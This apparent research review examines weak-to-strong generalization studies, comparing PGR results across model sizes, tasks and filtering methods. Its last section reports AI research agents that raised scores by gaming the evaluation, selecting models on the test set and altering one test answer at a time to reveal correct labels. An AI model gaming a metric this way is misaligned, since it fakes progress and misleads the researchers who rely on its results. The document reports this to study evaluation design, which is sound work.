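| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% |
| Same number of correct labels | 81.2% |

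PGR is misleading here because the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81, and training on random weak labels raises it only to about 0.83. *Trust Functions* therefore measures recovery from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 12% for random weak labels and 96% for selected ones. In eight multiple-choice comparisons, students trained on selected labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two. However, the trust network needs correct labels from a related task, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

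Wen and colleagues obtained high PGRs on chat preferences without giving their AI research agents any correct training labels. The best of the hand-tuned baselines, which included training only on the supervisor's most confident labels, reached a PGR of 0.23. One method the agents found kept the half of the weak labels that best fitted patterns in the strong model's internal state, and reached 0.75. This method resembles the probe filtering that failed for EleutherAI, but it removed far more labels and used several measures of fit.

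Another of the agents' methods reached 0.78. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each question and combines the weak label with the strong model's preference, which dominates where the supervisor seems unreliable. The method then trains a student on the combined labels and uses the student's predictions to improve the reliability estimates.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes it easier to find a method that suits one test set by chance. When Wen and colleagues tried the 0.78 method on a chat dataset with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's own preferences on that data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had failed to elicit those preferences because they had asked the model to choose between two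 replies in a single token, without reasoning first.

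## Whether larger students also gain more in other models and tasks

Testing whether the 2023 size trend holds in other models and tasks requires one supervisor, students of several sizes trained on its labels, and a ceiling model for each student. EleutherAI's replication had only one student. Four later studies provide more evidence, though only some varied student size. *Trust Functions* tests multiple-choice questions, chess and math, and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tests chat replies. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained students on a weaker model's written solutions. Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods using one pair of models.

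| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Student size varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Functions* | OLMo2 (1B–13B), Qwen3 (0.6B–14B) | Multiple choice, chess, math | Accuracy | Yes, with a fixed supervisor |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 (up to 8B) | Chat replies | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | Yes, but the supervisor changed too |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (0.5B–32B) | Math and science reasoning | Share of the gain from reinforcement learning | Yes, partly with a fixed supervisor |
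| Wen and colleagues | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, Qwen3-4B-Base | Chat preferences, math, coding | PGR | No |

These studies cover a much narrower range of sizes than the 2023 study. The largest Qwen3 student has about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, while pretraining compute in the GPT-4 series varied by a factor of about ten million.

### Multiple-choice questions

In *Trust Functions*, the smallest model of each family labeled questions from five multiple-choice datasets. Naive students trained on at most 2,000 randomly selected weak labels per dataset, and ceiling models trained on the same number of correct labels. The first student in each family is the supervisor's own base model. The PGRs below are calculated from the reported average accuracies. The last column shows recovery measured from the student's own starting point.

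| Supervisor | Student | Untrained | Naive | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery from own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (43.1%) | 1B | 43.1% | 49.0% | 49.6% | 0.91 | 91% |
| | 7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 48% |
| | 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%) | 0.6B | 52.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 0.71 | 71% |
| | 1.7B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 0.96 | 86% |
| | 4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.6% | 0.93 | 76% |
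| | 8B | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 0.96 | 82% |
| | 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 87% |

Neither family shows the steady rise that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks. Among the Qwen3 students larger than their supervisor, both measures stay roughly level. Among the OLMo2 students, recovery from the starting point falls sharply.

Much of that collapse comes from one dataset, OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions. Training on weak labels lowered the 13B student's accuracy there from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on correct labels raised it to 80.0%. Without OpenBookQA, the three OLMo2 students recover about 93%, 68% and 70% of their possible gains, so the share recovered still doesn't rise with student size, but it no longer collapses.

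The OLMo2 supervisor answered only 33.4% of the OpenBookQA questions correctly and the Qwen3 supervisor only 38.6%, yet all of the Qwen3 students improved. Poor labels may therefore not be enough to explain the OLMo2 results. The two families seem to respond differently to labels of similar accuracy, which is a reason not to generalize from either.

### Chess

The chess experiment in *Trust Functions* is closer to the 2023 setup. It uses puzzles from the same website and 50,000 weak labels per student, but the students made one pass over the labels instead of five. Base models almost never wrote a valid move in the required format, so the researchers first finetuned each supervisor on 10,000 correctly labeled puzzles. The table also includes students trained on weak labels that a trust function had selected as probably correct.

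| Supervisor | Student | Naive | Filtered | Ceiling | PGR, naive | PGR, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | 1B | 34.7% | 37.4% | 37.7% | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| | 7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| | 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | 0.6B | 10.6% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| | 1.7B | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| | 4B | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 | 0.97 |
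| | 8B | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| | 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 | 1.13 |

The OLMo2 results resemble those of 2023. Larger students are slightly more accurate, but their ceilings rise much faster, so PGR drops. The Qwen3 results don't fit that pattern, since the largest naive student almost reaches its ceiling.

However, the Qwen3 ceilings may be too low. They rise by less than four points between the 4B and 14B models, and OLMo2-13B reached 54.5% with the same number of correct labels. If Qwen3-14B could do as well, its naive PGR would be about 0.66 instead of 0.95. A 4B model also solved more of the puzzles after training on 25,000 correct labels (38.7%) than after training on 50,000 (36.3%).

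The student's 38.1% accuracy is also odd, because its supervisor scored only 6.9%. If the supervisor's labels were as inaccurate as its test answers, more than 90% of them were wrong. The student may mainly have learned to write moves in the required format and relied on chess knowledge from pretraining to choose them. Training another student on random legal moves would show how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

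The labels may have been better than the test score implies. On held-out puzzles, the average squared error of the Qwen3 trust function's predictions was 0.113. If 6.9% of the labels were correct, predicting a 6.9% chance for every label would give an error of only about 0.064. A well-calibrated trust function shouldn't do worse than that, so the share of correct labels in this test was probably higher than 6.9%.

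### Math and the choice of model family

For math, *Trust Functions* uses reinforcement learning that rewards a student for reaching the same answer as its supervisor. Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 4.3% of problems from the AIME competition, supervised a 4B and an 8B student. With weak labels chosen without a trust filter, the 4B student improved from 10.9% to 19.6% and the 8B student from 18.9% to 26.0%. Their PGRs are about 0.82 and 0.94, so the larger student recovered a greater share of its performance gap.

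Two students are too few to establish a trend, and their model family, Qwen, makes the gains harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen models can improve under "spurious rewards", which don't reliably track correct answers, so a Qwen student's gain doesn't prove that it learned from the content of the weak labels. The supervisor's ability also made little difference. An 8B student reached between 26.0% and 27.2% whether its supervisor had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters.

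The researchers trained Llama3.1-8B on answers from Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, using a different set of math problems. Unfiltered answers lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%. Filtered answers raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached when trained on correct answers. So the filter worked outside the Qwen family, but training on unfiltered answers did not.

### What the filter's correct labels contribute

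Filtering the weak labels removed the differences between student sizes on multiple-choice questions. Students of every size gained 93% to 114% as much as they would have from correct labels. But the filter, which chose at most 2,000 weak labels per dataset, was trained on about 100,000 correct labels from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

*Trust Functions* doesn't compare this with training the student directly on the MMLU labels. That comparison would separate the benefit of weak supervision from the benefit of a large set of correct answers to similar questions. The researchers also used correct labels to decide how many examples to keep from each multiple-choice dataset, though not which ones.

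The chess results allow a rough version of the missing comparison. A filter trained on 50,000 correctly labeled puzzles, as many as a ceiling model used, had a ROC AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for one trained on 1,000. Training directly on correct moves beat filtering by 12 to 13 percentage points for the 7B and 13B OLMo2 students, but filtering was better by about four points for Qwen3-14B.

Most of that four-point advantage came from the choice of puzzles. Qwen3-14B scored 43.6% when trained on the selected puzzles with correct moves, almost the same as with the supervisor's weak labels. A ceiling model trained on random puzzles scored 39.9%. A PGR above 1 here reflects a better set of training puzzles, and doesn't mean that training on weak labels works better than training on correct ones.

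The selected puzzles were easier than average, but that alone doesn't explain the gain. Students trained on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty did better than ordinary naive students at 1.7B and 4B, but worse at 8B and 14B.

The researchers also repeated the filtering in a chain, with each trained student supervising the next larger one. This resembles the bootstrapping that helped student models in chess in 2023.

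| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, directly from the 0.6B supervisor | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Naive chain | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Filtered, directly from the 0.6B supervisor | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered chain | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |

The filtered chain's advantage over direct filtering grows from 1.5 points at 4B to 4.1 points at 14B. Without the filter, the chain adds only about one point at 14B. The chain also beats filtered supervision directly from Qwen3-8B, which brings the 14B student to 46.1%.

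Each filter uses the internal state of a particular model, so every new supervisor in the chain needs its own filter, and each step requires correct labels. This is practical for chess, where labeled puzzles are plentiful, but people supervising a superhuman model might not have correct labels for the later steps.

### Closer supervisors and larger students in chat

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports two findings about size that seem to conflict. Gains were larger when a 3B model supervised a 7B model than when a 1.5B model supervised a 3B model, but a 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one.

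Both can hold because the first comparison changes the supervisor as well as the student. The student is roughly twice the supervisor's size in each pair, so the gap hardly changes while both models get larger. The second comparison keeps the student fixed and improves the supervisor. If better supervisors produce larger gains, both findings could follow whether larger students gain more or less from the same supervisor. These invented gains in win rate show how:

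| Supervisor → student | 1.5B → 3B | 1.5B → 7B | 3B → 7B | 7B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger students gain more | 8 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Larger students gain less | 8 | 6 | 13 | 17 |

Both rows are consistent with the two findings. Only comparing the first two columns could distinguish between the findings, and the paper's discussion doesn't include that comparison.

The measure also differs from PGR. GPT-4 judged how often a student's replies were better than a reference model's, and the gain is how much that rate rose from the student's own starting point. The measure doesn't use a ceiling model, so these gains could grow with student size even as the share of the gap recovered shrinks.

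The size findings also come from a special training method, and naive finetuning did badly. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.2% on two chat benchmarks before training. After it trained on replies from a 3B model, its score fell to 23.4%, about the same as the 3B model's own. When the replies came from a 3B model that had already had preference training and scored 37.8%, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35.9%.

In both cases the student ended up close to its supervisor, as we would expect from imitation. A written reply gives a student much more to imitate than a yes or no does, because every word is a label. That may be why naive finetuning didn't produce the gains here that it did on classification tasks.

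The paper's own method tries to pass on only what preference training changed in the supervisor. It compares the supervisor after that training with the same model before it, and scores each possible next token as

score = log *p*_after − (1 − α) · log *p*_before

Suppose α is 0.5, and preference training leaves one token's probability at 0.4 but raises another's from 0.1 to 0.3. The second token has the higher score, about −0.05 compared with −0.46, although it is still less likely than the first. The student first trains on replies generated this way, then trains to prefer them over its own.

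This raised Qwen2.5-7B to 52.7%, well above its supervisor's score. With Llama3.2-3B as the supervisor, it reached 51.7%, so the method doesn't require both models to be from the same family.

None of these four studies repeats the 2023 reward-modeling experiment with students of several sizes. Yao and colleagues trained reward models on public preference data in their study of pretraining checkpoints, but all their students had about seven billion parameters. In the work covered here, the evidence for a flat size trend in reward modeling therefore still comes only from the GPT-4 series.

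### Reasoning and the 94% figure

Yuan and colleagues report that students trained on a weaker model's step-by-step solutions recovered close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning. They measured this with PGR but used a different ceiling, the student's base model after reinforcement learning with correct answers.

The 94% comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, a set of competition problems called MATH. The 1.5B supervisor scored 59.0%, the 7B student scored 79.0%, and the same 7B model scored 80.2% after reinforcement learning. The student therefore made up 20.0 points of the 21.2-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained with reinforcement learning, or about 94%. The student started at 60.2%, so 18.8 of those 20.0 points were improvement over its own starting score.

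However, the researchers used correct answers to discard every supervisor solution that ended in a wrong answer. When the student trained on all of the supervisor's solutions, as in naive finetuning, it scored 71.2% and recovered 58%. The supervisor had also been trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers, but this is comparable to the 2023 study, where supervisors trained on correct labels.

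The recovered share didn't clearly rise with student size. With the same 1.5B supervisor, a 14B student recovered 52% on MATH without the filter and 79% with it, less than the 7B student in both cases. But the 7B student was specialized in math, so the difference may not be due to size. The 14B and 32B students make a better comparison. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 14B student recovered 47% without the filter and 71% with it, while the 32B student recovered 50% and 69%.

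Shares above 100% call for caution here too. With the filter, the 32B student averaged 175% under a 14B supervisor. But after reinforcement learning, the 14B and 32B models scored only about 1.6 points apart on MATH, so a small difference in the student's score changes the share a lot. Another benchmark has only 40 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 2.5 points.

The students seem to have learned more about how to write out a long solution than about which answers to give. Training the 7B student only on solutions with wrong final answers still raised its MATH score to 70.2%, almost as high as when it was trained on all the solutions. A 1.5B supervisor trained with reinforcement learning also produced a better student than a 32B supervisor trained without it (71.2% versus 67.2%). In one worked example, training lengthened the student's solution from 307 tokens to 984.

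These results fit the idea that weak supervision can draw out an ability the student already has, even when the supervisor often fails at the task. They don't show that errors are harmless, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. Removing the wrong solutions raised the score on MATH by almost eight points.

### A PGR of 0.97 without a larger student

The highest PGR on the chat preference task comes from a study that didn't vary student size. Wen and colleagues asked a model to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours and reached 0.97.

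Wen and colleagues don't say in their technical account which method scored 0.97. The best one they describe scored 0.93 and relies mainly on consistency in the strong model's own judgments. It has four steps:

1. A probe searches the strong model's internal state for a direction that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies swap places. This uses no labels. The weak labels only decide which end of the direction means "better".
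2. The method then compares the probe's verdicts with the weak labels. Pairs on which they agree count for more, and the student makes one training pass over the reweighted data.
3. Next, it makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that make the student's verdicts more confident and more consistent.
4. Finally, it repeats the process with 16 random seeds and combines the results.

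The third step scores a change with the average of

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *p*_swap)|) · |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the probability that the first reply is better, and *p*_swap is the same probability after the replies swap places. If *p* is 0.9 and *p*_swap is 0.2, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The expression uses neither the weak labels nor the correct answers, so a student that is consistently and confidently wrong would score as well as one that is right.

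The weak labels therefore have a much smaller role than in naive finetuning. Even poor labels are enough to determine the probe's direction, just as they were enough to identify sentiment in the earlier review-sorting example. More accurate labels would give the same direction, although they would improve the weighting in the second step.

When a method works this way, a high PGR mainly shows that the strong model already represents the intended concept and that the method can find it. That would be useful to someone who has only poor labels. But it gives little evidence about whether students trained on a supervisor's labels generalize past its errors, which is what the 2023 size trend measured. Wen and colleagues state that they allowed methods that don't rely on generalization.

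Such a method could also find the wrong concept. If the most consistent direction tracked reply length and the weak labels happened to correlate with length, the labels would give that direction a sign and the later steps would strengthen it.

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods worked on other data, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best-scoring one worked on both math and coding. The other worked on math but failed on coding, where the strong model's unaided predictions were much worse. The trial with Claude Sonnet 4, which found no significant gain, used the method that had scored 0.78 instead of the best one. So it doesn't show whether the best method would work on a larger student, and they warn that ideas found on small models may not work on larger ones.

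Some of the agents' attempts raised PGR by avoiding the weak-to-strong problem altogether. Besides choosing the most common answer to each math problem, they found several other shortcuts:

- On coding tasks, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct solutions.
- They wrote and ran tests on the code to find out directly whether it worked.
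- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best on the test set, and used it to train the next one.
- They changed the answer to one test question at a time and checked whether the reported PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer.

The researchers hadn't predicted any of these shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Test questions from other sources didn't expose every shortcut, because some patterns in the math and coding data also held in those questions. The agents therefore searched for methods on the chat data, which was harder to exploit.

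One way to measure the supervisor's contribution would be to rerun a high-scoring method with much worse weak labels while keeping the original supervisor's accuracy in the PGR formula. If PGR hardly fell, the student's performance would depend little on the quality of its supervision. Repeating the test with larger students would show whether they need their supervisors less or learn more from them.
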